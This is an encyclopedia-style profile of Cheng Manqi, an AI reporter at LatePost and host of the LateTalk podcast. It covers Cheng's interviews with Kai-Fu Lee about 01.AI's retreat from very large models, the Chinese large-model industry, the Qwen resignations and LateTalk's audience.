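# Cheng Manqi: AI Reporter at LatePost and Host of the LateTalk Podcast

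## Cheng Manqi's role at LatePost and the industry Cheng covers

Cheng Manqi (程曼祺) reports on artificial intelligence for LatePost (晚点LatePost), a Chinese business and technology publication that reaches its readers mainly through the messaging app WeChat. Cheng also hosts LateTalk (晚点聊), LatePost's interview podcast. Much of Cheng's work is about the Chinese companies that train large models (大模型), the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots and similar products.

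Rephonic's *晚点聊 LateTalk*, a page in a commercial podcast directory, reproduces the notes to recent episodes, and one set lists Cheng as host. That episode covered the upheaval in early March 2026 at Qwen, Alibaba's family of large models, where Lin Junyang had offered to resign and several other team leaders were leaving. The sources used here do not give Cheng's formal title, the date Cheng joined LatePost, or any earlier employer or beat. "AI reporter" therefore describes Cheng's work and may not be the official title.

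LatePost covers AI broadly. Before the Spring Festival of 2026, LateTalk released a seven-chapter review of the year covering models, applications, the competition between ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, start-ups, embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines), AI hardware, and the people in the field. A reporter on this beat has to follow both listed internet companies with enormous revenues and start-ups that, until recently, published no accounts.

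### LatePost

Telum Media, which sells a database of media contacts, interviewed LatePost's chief editor for *Telum Talks To... Huang Junjie, Chief Editor / Partner, LatePost*. Huang said that the business magazine Caijing was a minority shareholder but did not say who held the rest. Huang's title of "partner" may mean that senior staff have a stake. The newsroom had 14 reporters and editors, was hiring, and planned to set up desks for particular beats.

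The interview is undated, so the figure of 14 may be out of date. Huang mentioned 晚点早知道, a new WeChat account for daily news of stock-market listings, which LatePost had launched "in August" of an unnamed year. Huang also spoke of unpredicted events that had shaken the market, and named Tencent, Alibaba, Meituan, Didi and Beike as the giants worth watching. These details would fit 2021, when a government campaign against internet platforms pulled their share prices down, but that is a guess. AI does not come up in the interview, and a Chinese technology editor would be unlikely to leave it out after early 2023. The figure therefore probably describes LatePost before large models were a beat, and is a poor guide to how many people work there now.

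A news account on WeChat, unlike a website, can send out only a limited number of items a day. Huang named this cap, together with the difficulty of making money on the platform, as the main limitation of building a news organisation there. LatePost planned at the time to publish short daily items on the new account, with other channels to follow, and to produce more long-form work as well. The cap would seem to favour a few long, heavily edited pieces over many short ones, though Huang did not say so.

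Huang was firmer about what makes a story good, saying that the editorial team judges quality and does not go by page views. Huang granted that news will never draw readers the way emotional or provocative material does, but argued that what people read also shapes them as an audience. Huang still saw some value in page views, and thought a count on WeChat meant more than one on a website or news aggregator, because most WeChat readers arrive through links from friends, and people share only what they consider valuable or important. These comments are an editor's account of their own publication, so they are better evidence of LatePost's aims than of how it picks stories in practice.

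Huang did not discuss censorship with Telum. *Zhang Feng on China's New Media* (Liu, 2026) includes a Chinese blogger's explanation of how censorship works in the era of WeChat. Censorship makes omissions in LatePost's coverage of AI companies hard to interpret. If an interview doesn't mention regulation, for example, readers cannot tell whether the reporter never asked about it or the answer was not published.

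### The companies

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within months China had many would-be equivalents. Xinmin Evening News' *百模大战”抢滩智慧未来* (2023) counted dozens of large models from Chinese companies, universities and research institutes by early July 2023, and used what became the common name for the period, the "hundred-model war". The models it named ahead of that summer's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai came from Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime, all established companies. TMTPost's *Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days* (2023), from the same summer, described the Chinese models as much alike, and as products unveiled at launch events before anyone could sell them.

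Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported that exhibitors at the 2024 Shanghai conference were discussing price wars and how anyone would make a profit, and that many had picked a specialised line of business. In 2023, they recalled, exhibitors had competed on the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and had mostly shown simple demonstrations. DeepSeek, a research-focused Chinese lab, had helped to start the price war. It had found ways to run models much more cheaply, including a "mixture of experts" design, where only some parts of the model work on any given piece of text. Rivals then had to cut their prices.

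In January 2025, Xinmin Weekly (2025) sorted the surviving companies into three groups: the internet giants, the new start-ups, and the older AI companies. Alibaba can pay for model training out of its other businesses, while a start-up has to persuade investors every year or so that it can still compete. One way to do that is to release many models. StepFun, founded in April 2023, released 11 in ten months of 2024, according to a March 2025 report in Xinmin Weekly (2025).

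StepFun also gave away two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Such releases became another way to compete. The company gives up some control and some sales in the hope of gaining users, outside improvements and a reputation. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, did the same with its reasoning model M1 in June 2025. China Daily's *Shanghai AI company launches open-source model* (2025) relayed the company's claims that M1 beat every closed Chinese model on complex tasks and offered the best value in the industry. Outside tests have since given Chinese labs firmer support. In early 2026, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found several Chinese models in the top ten of a software-repair benchmark.

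MiniMax is worth a closer look, because it shows how such a company lives before and after it has to open its books. Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, traced its history. Yan Junjie, who had been a vice-president at SenseTime, registered the company in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT. The game studio miHoYo was an early backer, and a first formal funding round in 2022 brought in about $30 million. Most Chinese AI start-ups at the time went after corporate contracts. MiniMax went after consumers, with Talkie, an app for chatting with invented characters, and Hailuo, which makes videos. Its nearest rivals made different bets:

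| Company | Origin | Main bet |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Former SenseTime staff | Consumer apps, many of them used abroad |
| Zhipu | Tsinghua University | Business customers, academic research |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, an AI researcher | The Kimi chatbot, which handles very long texts |
| Baichuan | Wang Xiaochuan, former head of the search company Sogou | Products for particular industries |

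MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong on January 9, 2026, one day after Zhipu. They closed at HK$345, up 109 percent, which implies an offer price of about HK$165. Turing Post gives two figures for the company's value that evening, one above HK$90 billion and one above HK$100 billion, so it can only be estimated at around $12 billion. Private investors had valued it at $4.2 billion shortly before the listing. MiniMax was spending roughly nine times its revenue on research and development, and it planned to spend about 90 percent of the proceeds on that too. Turing Post described a Chinese AI listing as a way "to buy oxygen", which seems fair given this spending.

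### What a founder interview is worth

For most of the period Cheng has covered, the start-ups were private. A private company does not have to publish its revenue, losses, computing cluster size or the names of people who have left. Outsiders can try the products, look at benchmark scores (which the company may have selected), and hear what investors reveal. For anything else they depend on people inside the company, among whom the founder has the broadest view.

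From 2021 to 2023, MiniMax repeatedly failed to build a mixture-of-experts model. Training was unstable, running costs were too high, and the team scrapped the work and restarted several times before it had something usable in late 2023. None of this was public at the time, and from outside MiniMax looked like a company drifting without a plan. It began to release apps in 2023, but nobody could tell from using them how many experiments had failed. For the public to learn that, someone had to tell the story in more detail than a press statement would.

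Long interviews also show what executives believe, which matters a good deal when a company is mostly a bet on where the technology is going. After OpenAI showed its video generator Sora in February 2024, Yang of Moonshot argued on a podcast that generating video and simulating the physical world have essentially the same objective. Wang of Baichuan, also on a podcast, called Sora a passing stage and not a road to human-level AI. Knowing this, a reader can make a decent guess at what each company would spend its money on next. DeepSeek is probably the best-known case. When foreign readers became curious about the lab in late 2024, much of what they could learn about its thinking came from a translated interview that its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had given that July to an offshoot of 36Kr, another Chinese business outlet. Cheng had no part in that interview, but it shows how widely a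 single long conversation can be read when a company publishes little beyond technical papers.

The weakness is that the founder chooses what to say, and often says it years afterwards. In an interview with the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao, cited by Turing Post, Yan recalled that engineers at Baidu, where he was an intern in 2014, saw speech recognition improve smoothly as they added data and computing power. He said China had therefore encountered the "scaling law" first but failed to use it. This may well be true, but it also suits the founder of a company built on scaling, and an interviewer can do little to test it on the spot.

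User numbers also need careful reading. Yan has argued that a large user base does not make a model smarter and that MiniMax does not steer by its count of monthly users. Yet when Global Times (2026) asked after the listing whether AI was in a bubble, Yan cited MiniMax's 212 million users, a total still growing fast, as proof that demand was real. The two positions are compatible, since demand for a product is different from the intelligence of a model. But a user total is weak evidence of how many people pay, or of whether a company losing this much money is worth its share price, which is what people who worry about a bubble usually have in mind. A good interviewer would ask about that next, and the chance to follow up is the main reason to prefer a long interview to a speech such as the one Mars Xue (2026), a vice-president of MiniMax, gave at the Shanghai Forum, which began with thanks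 and the company slogan.

Founders have good reasons to give these interviews. In MiniMax's first meetings with investors, some people dismissed Yan as a fraud, and a start-up in that position needs to look credible to other investors and to the engineers it wants to hire. Yan later said that, given another chance, MiniMax would have released its models openly from the first day, and came to think that the team had underrated technical reputation. A long interview in a publication that investors and engineers read is an inexpensive way to build that reputation. It also lets the founder answer rumours and explain a change of direction before a competitor does.

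The reporter gets access, which founders can withdraw. If a reporter embarrasses one founder, others may decline interviews. This doesn't mean anyone at LatePost softens questions, but reporters have an incentive to do so. They usually counter it by also interviewing lower-level employees. The notes to Cheng's Qwen episode disclose that the information came mostly from front-line researchers and that the view from Alibaba's management was still to come.

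Since Yan's company listed on the stock market in January 2026, readers have been able to compare Yan's earlier statements with a prospectus and regular accounts. Interviews with Yan are now more useful as a record of intentions than as a source of figures. Moonshot had reportedly turned down a listing at that point to raise more money privately, so outsiders still depended about as much as before on what Yang chose to tell interviewers.

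## Written interviews and reports on large-model companies

In January 2025 Cheng interviewed Kai-Fu Lee, a veteran technology investor who founded the large-model start-up 01.AI (零一万物) in 2023. At the time, 01.AI was handing most of its model-training staff to Alibaba. *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025), a reprint on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, names Cheng as the author in its closing lines.

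The January interview with Lee is the only LatePost interview with a large-model founder whose byline is confirmed as Cheng's. Two others may also be Cheng's. LatePost interviewed Lee in May 2024, and the January text suggests that Cheng was there, because Lee asks whether the interviewer remembers a plan they had discussed. LatePost also published an interview with Yan Junjie of MiniMax in early 2025, but its byline is unconfirmed.

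### Kai-Fu Lee and 01.AI's retreat

In the first days of 2025, rumours spread that 01.AI was short of money, laying people off and selling itself to Alibaba. Lee denied the sale overnight on WeChat, according to 扬帆出海 (2025), a Chinese site for companies expanding abroad, and LatePost interviewed him the next day. He confirmed much of the story, saying that 01.AI and Alibaba had set up a joint laboratory and that most of 01.AI's training and infrastructure staff would join it as Alibaba employees. 01.AI would stop training very large models and keep to faster, cheaper ones. Lee said Alibaba was not acquiring the company's assets, but wouldn't disclose whether Alibaba was paying anything.

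Cheng's most productive questions were about dates. When Lee mentioned that 01.AI had given up on very large models "quite early", Cheng asked when. Lee described May 2024, when the company released Yi-Large and realised that it was neither fast nor cheap. Cheng asked again when the company had made the decision. Lee then said that it had dropped Yi-XLarge, the bigger model meant to follow, between May and June 2024.

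That answer is awkward for 01.AI. At the launch of Yi-Large, Lee had announced that the company was already training Yi-XLarge, a model with a trillion parameters. Less than a week later, the company held a press call, which the overseas Chinese site Wenxuecity (2024) transcribed. When asked whether bigger models were coming, Huang Wenhao, who ran pre-training (the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text), said that 01.AI would always pursue them because its mission was artificial general intelligence, or AGI. By Lee's dates, the company changed its mind within weeks of that call. It doesn't seem to have told the public until January.

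In Lee's version, he also spotted the problem early, which is more flattering than running into trouble in December. When Cheng said the change looked sudden, Lee replied that nothing had forced it. Cheng did not ask what seems the obvious next question, why 01.AI had let the announcement about Yi-XLarge stand for seven months, and the interview is weaker without it.

Another of Cheng's questions, which looks better with hindsight, was why a start-up as close to Alibaba as 01.AI still trained its own small models when big companies release models in a range of sizes. Lee said that a company should stop pre-training once its results are no better than those of open-source models, but that no open model could yet replace Yi-Lightning, the cheap model 01.AI had launched in October 2024. He said he would be pragmatic if that changed. Cheng also asked whether DeepSeek had built a lasting technical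 lead. Lee said that DeepSeek was doing very well, that its advantages were similar to 01.AI's, and that he would need to watch for longer.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 later that month. By March 20, Lee had told Bloomberg that his company had fully embraced DeepSeek and was selling businesses the tools to use it, according to a summary of the interview on 01.AI's website (2025). He compared DeepSeek to the kernel of Windows and 01.AI's platform to the rest of the operating system. In November 2025, Lee told Bloomberg that 01.AI takes the best open-source models, trains them further and adapts them for customers, according to a summary on Tencent News (2025). The company may have continued pre-training small models for a while, but within about ten weeks of the LatePost interview its business no longer depended on them.

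Lee's reasons for the retreat were partly technical. He thought the scaling law had run into diminishing returns. Going from one chip to ten might give the value of 9.5 chips, he said, while going from 100,000 to a million might give the value of only 300,000. These numbers look illustrative, since he gave no measurements. He saw the largest models as now most useful as "teachers" that label data and write synthetic text for training smaller models, and said Anthropic and OpenAI already worked this way.

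Cheng pointed out that both of those companies train their own teacher models. Lee more or less conceded the point, saying that Chinese start-ups had fewer chips and much less money, so 01.AI would rely on a big company for its teacher. Cheng then asked about OpenAI's o1, which improves its answers by using more computation for reasoning and seemed to open a second route for scaling. Lee took o1 as another argument for fast models, because reasoning in many steps multiplies any delay. That is a reasonable point about speed, but it doesn't settle whether scaling was reaching its limits. Models have kept improving quickly since then, partly through the route Cheng raised.

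Lee said more about revenue than about costs. He said that 01.AI had revenue of more than 100 million yuan in 2024 and would make several times that in 2025. Cheng asked how, and whether selling to businesses would end as it had for the previous generation of Chinese AI companies, which took on difficult custom projects and delivered them late. Lee answered that 01.AI would form joint ventures with industry partners, and that it was still discussing eight-figure contracts in gaming, energy, cars and finance. Rumours of money trouble had prompted the interview, but it leaves out how much cash 01.AI had left. When Cheng raised the rumours near the start, Lee replied by describing the joint laboratory, and Cheng moved on to whether the company had considered a sale. One investor told 扬帆出海 that the six leading start-ups had enough money to last between one and three years.

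Lee also said that, as a rule of thumb, a start-up whose losses are five, ten or twenty times its revenue will not survive hard questions about its business. But MiniMax's share price doubled on its first day of trading, even though its listing prospectus reported a net loss of more than nine times its revenue for the first nine months of 2025. The hard questions may come later for MiniMax than Lee expected.

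Cheng had clearly done some reporting before the interview. LatePost knew that 01.AI wanted to split off its games business so the business could raise money separately, and Lee confirmed that preparations had begun. Cheng had also collected two theories of Alibaba's motive, that it wanted to rescue its investment or to gather talent, and Lee told Cheng to ask Alibaba. Huang Wenhao had left 01.AI by then, and when Cheng asked what part ByteDance had played in the departure, Lee laughed and said he didn't know. According to the article's introduction, ByteDance was about to move its Beijing model researchers into the building where Lee had founded 01.AI, and reportedly had $7 billion to spend on large models that year. LatePost said this was more than all the leading Chinese start-ups had ever raised.

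The interview was not an exclusive. Lee also spoke to 36Kr, and an English version of that conversation, KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, dates from the same week. In it he also argues that only giants can afford very large models. 36Kr reported that members of the pre-training team had received offers from Alibaba's Tongyi division by late December, a detail missing from LatePost's text. Lee told Cheng that 01.AI had carried out the plan in January, so the move was probably further along than he let on. He also told her that he was giving the interview because he felt a need to clear things up. A founder who wants to do that will talk to several outlets, so the access is less impressive than it first looks.

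Cheng asked Lee nothing about safety or regulation. Lee complained of chip shortages, but neither he nor Cheng went into the export controls behind them. They discussed open-source models as competition, but not whether letting anyone download a powerful model is risky. The closest thing to a question about society came near the end, when Cheng recalled Lee's view that work is a curse left over from the Industrial Revolution and asked how he would spend his time if a "super agent" did all the work. This is a single interview about a company in trouble, so it is poor evidence of what Cheng asks elsewhere.

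The English text of the Wallstreetcn reprint is a confusing machine translation. LatePost appears as "Late Night", "Late Point" and "Later", and 01.AI appears under at least three names, so an English reader could easily finish the interview without knowing who asked the questions.

The headline is a more serious problem. LatePost's original title mentioned teams merging into Alibaba, and Wallstreetcn added that 01.AI "will no longer pursue AGI". Cheng had asked Lee exactly that, and he replied that pursuing AGI takes ample ammunition and that his priority was to obtain some. Wallstreetcn's claim is a fair inference, given what Lee had just said about very large models, but he avoided saying it. An automatic summary above the article also describes most of 01.AI's team as joining Alibaba, but Lee was referring to most of two teams.

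### Yan Junjie and the "vanity metric"

People writing about MiniMax cite a LatePost interview as the source for Yan calling daily active users a "vanity metric". Daily active users are the number of people who use a product on a given day. A vanity metric is a figure that impresses investors as it rises but doesn't show that the business is improving. A company can raise its daily user count for as long as it can pay for advertising.

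KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* (2025), another translation from 36Kr, reports the same argument in more detail, quoting Yan from a "recent interview" without naming the outlet or interviewer. Yan said that Chinese AI had for two years been under a misconception, "the belief that more users equals faster model improvement", which led companies to spend enormous sums on users. KrASIA cites an estimate that the ten most-advertised large-model apps in China had together spent about 1.5 billion yuan on advertising since Moonshot began advertising heavily.

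The belief probably came from the previous generation of Chinese apps. Swipes on a short-video app provide data that improves the feed, and a better feed attracts more viewers, who provide more data. A chatbot gets much less useful data from someone who asks for a recipe and leaves, because the conversation seldom shows whether the answer was right. If that is correct, a company that pays to acquire ten million users gets a large computing bill and little training data.

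Users are still useful as judges. On the 01.AI press call in May 2024, Huang Wenhao praised LMSYS, a public leaderboard where people ask models their own questions and vote on the answers. He argued that nobody can train a model specially for these questions because nobody can predict them. This doesn't weaken Yan's argument much, since a leaderboard can work with far fewer people than the apps were paying to reach.

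Lee made a similar complaint to Cheng that January about consumer apps that stop growing once the advertising stops. He then gave up the largest models and looked for paying business customers, while Yan put more weight on the models and began to release them openly. Yan has continued to do so. MiniMax's website announces the open release of H3, a video model, which followed the open language models of 2025. KrASIA's article presents open release as a matter of reputation and technical progress, without discussing safety.

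Yan had reason to be relaxed about user numbers. MiniMax's Talkie app reportedly had almost 30 million monthly users in December 2024, and the company's total across its products was 212 million about a year later. Tech Buzz China's *YAN Junjie (闫俊杰)* (2026) gives the total as 2.36 billion, probably a slip for 236 million.

None of this can be counted as Cheng's work unless the byline confirms it. The quotations also include only Yan's answers, not the questions, so they don't show whether an interviewer had to press for the point or Yan had prepared it.

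### Other interviewers, and the question of timing

Several people were interviewing large-model founders in these years:

| Date | Founder | Interviewer or outlet | Cheng's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Yu Lili, 暗涌Waves | No |
| 2024 | Yang Zhilin, Moonshot; Wang Xiaochuan, Baichuan | Zhang Xiaojun | No |
| May 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | LatePost | Probably |
| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | 暗涌Waves | No |
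| January 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | LatePost | Yes |
| Early 2025 | Yan Junjie, MiniMax | LatePost | Unconfirmed |
| December 2025 | Yan Junjie, MiniMax | Luo Yonghao | No |

The earliest of these was probably the most valuable. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu Lili 于丽丽, 2023) includes an interview with Liang and covers a quantitative hedge fund that had just named its new AI laboratory DeepSeek. Yu published it in May 2023, when hardly anyone outside Chinese finance had reason to care about the fund. Cheng's interview with Lee in January 2025 is also proper reporting, but it took a well-known man through a story that was already in the news.

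Other interviews from the period give a fuller account of how founders thought about the technology. *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*, a set of English translations on the forum LessWrong, includes a two-hour conversation about why Moonshot built its Kimi chatbot around very long inputs. Yang argued that a model that could read a person's whole history with it without losing anything would not need separate fine-tuning to suit that person. 扬帆出海 carried an interview with Wang soon after the release of o1 in September 2024. He called the model an upgrade of the existing approach rather than a departure from it. It isn't certain that Zhang conducted either interview.

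Wang also expected at least one Chinese large-model start-up to succeed against the giants. Four months later, Cheng asked Lee how likely it was that all of them would fail, and Lee said there was no chance of it. Cheng then suggested that they might survive but not become the new giants people had hoped for. Lee replied that this could happen only if AI applications turned out less disruptive than people imagined, and he didn't believe they would. This second question was much harder to dismiss, and it remains open even though two of the start-ups have since listed their shares.

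Going by these dates, Cheng was interviewing large-model founders by January 2025 and probably by May 2024. Lee's return to LatePost during a bad week also suggests that he thought the first interview was fair, or at least useful. It's harder to say that Cheng led the field then, since others had already interviewed Liang and Yang, and Lee must have agreed to talk partly because of LatePost's name. Translations don't help much in comparing the interviewers either. Liang's 2023 interview had a named English translator and Cheng's was machine-translated, but foreign readers would have wanted to know about DeepSeek whoever asked the questions.

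By the end of 2025, founders could also give interviews to Luo Yonghao, who has a large following of his own. He interviewed Yan that December, only weeks before MiniMax's listing.

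## Hosting the LateTalk podcast

LatePost has run the interview show LateTalk since about 2021, and by the end of 2025 listeners knew Cheng as one of its hosts. Telum Media's *LatePost rolls out LateTalk*, an undated launch notice, lists the show's subjects as the internet industry, business profiles, technology and consumption, with no specific mention of AI. It calls Honghao Gao a co-host but names no other host. There was presumably at least one more, who may have been Cheng. The launch year is based on Rephonic, which listed the show as five years old in what was probably March 2026.

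The earliest episode whose notes name Cheng as host is the March 2026 one about Alibaba's Qwen team, but Cheng had almost certainly been hosting for longer. Around December 2025, a listener in China left a two-star review on Apple Podcasts telling the "new male host" to learn from "manqi". The reviewer thought the new host said too little of substance and didn't guide his guests well. That complaint only makes sense if regular listeners already knew Cheng, but it doesn't show how long Cheng had been hosting.

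LateTalk released about one episode a week between February 25, 2025, when episode 102 appeared, and April 30, 2026, when episode 163 appeared. If the show started in 2021, the first 102 episodes took between three and a little over four years, or roughly one every two weeks. So the pace increased considerably at some point, though these figures don't show when.

The show's shift to AI is just as hard to date. Every episode in the early 2026 notes that Rephonic reproduces is about AI or robots. Around October 2025, a listener in Singapore asked whether the show could cover anything else, because it had become monotonous. But in about 2024, a reviewer was arguing about how much American and Chinese factors had each contributed to some problem, which doesn't sound like a response to an episode on large models. This evidence is thin, but it fits a gradual shift that was mostly complete by 2025.

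### Explaining DeepSeek

Episode 102 was about DeepSeek's open-source releases, with Wang Zihan, a doctoral student, as the guest. DeepSeek had released R1 as an open-weight model that January. On February 24 it began a week of daily releases of software it uses to train and run its models, and the episode came out on the second day.

People tend to call both open-weight models and the software released for building them "open source", but the two serve different users. Many people can use an open-weight model, while the software mostly interests engineers who want to train or serve their own models as cheaply as DeepSeek does. DeepSeek did not release its training data in either case, so outsiders could use and adapt R1 but could not retrace how the company had made it. These distinctions are easier to explain in a long conversation with someone who works in the field than in a news item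 about the day's release.

The episode also covered Wang's experience as a victim of the misuse of an open model. None of the other episodes discussed here comes as close to the risks of AI, though this one does so through a guest's experience rather than Cheng's opinion. It also bears on a subject missing from her interview with Kai-Fu Lee a month earlier, which is that a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them and so has few ways to help someone harmed by a copy.

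LateTalk returned to DeepSeek in episode 163, which was about the company's V4 model. When a company publishes little except technical papers, the best guest a podcast can get is often an outside specialist who can read them. A specialist may also be more candid than a founder about a model's weaknesses.

### Founders as guests

None of the recent episodes on Rephonic has a large-model founder as its guest. The closest is Han Fengtao, founder and chief executive of the robotics company Spirit AI (千寻智能), which had just raised almost 2 billion yuan at a valuation above 10 billion yuan. Rephonic's version of the episode notes doesn't name a host, so it's unclear whether Cheng hosted the interview.

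The notes open with a quotation, presumably from Han, that 2026 is not the life-or-death year for putting robots to practical use. He may be right, but he has just raised so much money that he can be patient, and a founder with six months of cash left would probably answer differently. Han is a good person to ask because, unlike a younger founder, he can compare this boom with an earlier one from experience. He began building intelligent robots in 2016, during a previous wave of enthusiasm for AI, and saw investors fight for shares in companies then much as they do now.

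Han's co-founder, Gao Yang, is one of those younger people, a researcher who came back from Berkeley to join Tsinghua University. He had already appeared on LateTalk twice, in episodes 112 and 149. At one episode a week, those would have come out around May 2025 and January 2026, so LateTalk gave one start-up three episodes in less than a year. Repeat interviews can be useful because a host who has heard Gao explain the technology can ask Han whether the business is keeping up with it, and can check a forecast from the spring against what had happened by winter. But three long conversations are also a lot of publicity for a company that is raising money, and its competitors may not have had the same chance.

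Another recent guest, Chen Yusen, runs MuleRun, a marketplace for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). Chen founded the security company Chaitin (长亭科技) at 22, after graduating from Zhejiang University, and sold it to Alibaba Cloud five years later. His new company is based on the assumption that people with no technical background will be able to make agents themselves, now that AI tools such as Claude Code write so much of the software. The notes compare this to 3D printing for applications. 3D printers let anyone make things at home, but most people still buy them from shops. MuleRun will also need buyers for its agents.

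### The Qwen episode

The episode that is definitely Cheng's runs for less than 20 minutes, apparently without a guest, and goes through what happened at Qwen on March 3 and 4, 2026. According to the notes, it also corrects several widely repeated but unfounded claims and reviews the team's reorganisations since 2023 for signs of what was coming.

Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, handed in his resignation on the afternoon of March 3, and the news spread through a small circle inside the team, according to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead*. Early the next morning he posted on X, "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Yu Bowen, who led post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant), left the same day. Geopolitechs also listed the head of Qwen Code among the departures. Alibaba at first gave no official explanation.

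At first, it was unclear whether Lin had left the company. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* cited a source who said he had not yet left, though an all-hands meeting at the AI lab suggested he was unlikely to come back. The newsletter's own view was that a reorganisation, fights over resources and pressure to make money had pushed him out. By March 10, Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) was reporting his departure as fact. Rumours spread quickly amid such uncertainty, so a short episode from a newsroom with sources inside the team is probably worth more in the first few days than a polished one a month later.

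It helped that LatePost had already reported the resignations in an exclusive, which the notes link to. Recode China AI relied on LatePost for the date of Lin's resignation and the detail that it had surprised Alibaba's leadership. The newsletter also called LatePost one of China's most reliable technology outlets, though this is one writer's opinion of the publication as a whole.

The notes do not list the claims that Cheng set out to correct, so it is difficult to judge how well the corrections have held up. Cheng disclosed in the notes that most of the sources were front-line researchers, and Geopolitechs described strong emotional reactions in the team. People in that position know exactly who left and when, but they are less reliable on why management acted as it did, and most of the rumours would have been about motive. Cheng rightly promised in the notes that LatePost would keep following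 the story.

### Cheng's own opinions

Cheng mostly asks questions on LateTalk, so the episodes leave little record of Cheng's own opinions. The review of the year in AI that the show released before the Spring Festival of 2026 may be an exception, because one person presents all of it. Rephonic's version of the notes is in the first person but doesn't name the presenter. Cheng seems the most likely presenter, given how much of the AI beat Cheng covers, but the show had at least one other host by then. The opinions in the review can't safely be attributed to Cheng until the speaker can be identified from the show's full notes or the recording.

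The notes contain few opinions. The closest is a half-joking remark that something big in AI is bound to happen around the Spring Festival. The remark has some basis, since OpenAI showed Sora during the holiday season in 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 shortly before the festival in 2025. The choice of chapters is a little more revealing, since none of the seven is about safety or regulation, though either could still come up in, for instance, the chapter on models.

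The show notes don't include any view of Cheng's own on AI risk, whether worried or dismissive. This is weak evidence about Cheng's views, because show notes are written to attract listeners, and Cheng may have discussed risk at length in an episode whose notes don't mention it.

### What listeners think

LateTalk does well for a specialist show. In about March 2026, Rephonic listed it 16th among business podcasts on Apple's charts in both China and Hong Kong, and 214th in the United States. Among all podcasts, it ranked 156th in China, 141st in Hong Kong and 101st in Singapore, though chart positions can change daily. Rephonic also showed an average rating of 4.3 out of 5, from 155 ratings.

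A few of the reviews are critical, and listeners disagree about the pace. Around 2024, one listener asked whether the host was an AI, complaining that they read from a script too fast and not very clearly. The reviewer liked the content and gave three stars. About a year later, another listener gave five stars and wrote that 1.25 times normal speed was just right. Neither named the host, so it would be unfair to assume the complaint was about Cheng. The listener who was tired of AI also gave three stars. Rephonic shows only five written reviews, and people who write reviews are seldom typical listeners.

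Apple's figures also leave out a large part of the audience, because many people in China listen on the podcast app Xiaoyuzhou (小宇宙). Rephonic has no figures for LateTalk there.

### AI podcasts and the Chinese public

In *中文播客的公共价值报告* ("Report on the Public Value of Chinese Podcasts"), Li Mengying and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University examine whether shows like LateTalk matter to anyone outside the industry. The report never mentions LateTalk itself, so it can only describe the environment in which Cheng works. Xiaoyuzhou collaborated on the study and supplied data, and it has an obvious interest in the finding that podcasts are good for public life.

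The researchers searched episode titles and descriptions on the app for 16 AI terms, such as "GPT" and "open-source model", and found 1,625 closely related episodes. The number of episodes jumped after ChatGPT, after Sora and after DeepSeek's open releases. They then examined 31 episodes about Sora. Two AI researchers in Silicon Valley explained the technology on podcasts almost as soon as OpenAI announced it. Later in 2024 the discussion moved on to Chinese rivals and practical uses, and by December people were comparing finished products.

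The best part of the study is its account of an argument over whether video models are "world simulators", as OpenAI had described them. OpenAI meant that a system that predicts video well must have learned something about how the physical world behaves. Li Chongxuan, an associate professor at Renmin University, objected that current models only make video that looks real, and contain no explicit model of physical laws. Ding Lei, who has written a book on generative AI, thought OpenAI's Sora could be a useful approximation even if it wasn't a true simulator, for example when film-makers want to preview a scene.

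Li and colleagues conclude that podcasts of this kind help the public see the future of AI as undecided and open to debate, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Nearly all the guests they name build the technology, study it, invest in it or use it for creative work. The two disputes they highlight are arguments among specialists about what will work: whether video models simulate the world, and whether vision is a better route than text to human-level AI. They give no example of a guest asking whether a system should exist at all, or who would be harmed if it went wrong. LateTalk's recent guests come from much the same groups.

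Xiaoyuzhou's audience is narrow too. Of its users, 68 percent are women, more than 83 percent are between 18 and 35, and 58 percent live in the largest and richest cities. The researchers concede that podcasts have trouble reaching the wider public and that critics often call them elitist. LateTalk's listeners may well differ from the average, since a business show about AI probably attracts more engineers and investors.

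These listeners are patient, however. Episodes on the app average 59 minutes, and 61.5 percent of users listen to an episode all the way through. They also care about what the host does. In a part of the study about the American election, one listener found an expert too dense for most people when speaking alone. The listener praised Xu Tao, who hosts another show, for stopping the same expert at important moments to clarify things. The LateTalk reviewer who preferred "manqi" to the new host was asking for the same skill.

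Cheng's Qwen episode doesn't fit what the app's editors usually promote. They recommend three episodes a day, and the researchers found that only about a tenth of the 2024 selections had a single speaker. The editors also said they would rather wait for a deeper discussion than feature something the day after an event. Cheng's newsroom was already covering the story, but few other podcasters could have made a news episode this quickly. Of the 1,540 hosts who gave usable answers to the researchers' survey, 5.1 percent treated podcasting as their main job, and the median show had 189 subscribers.
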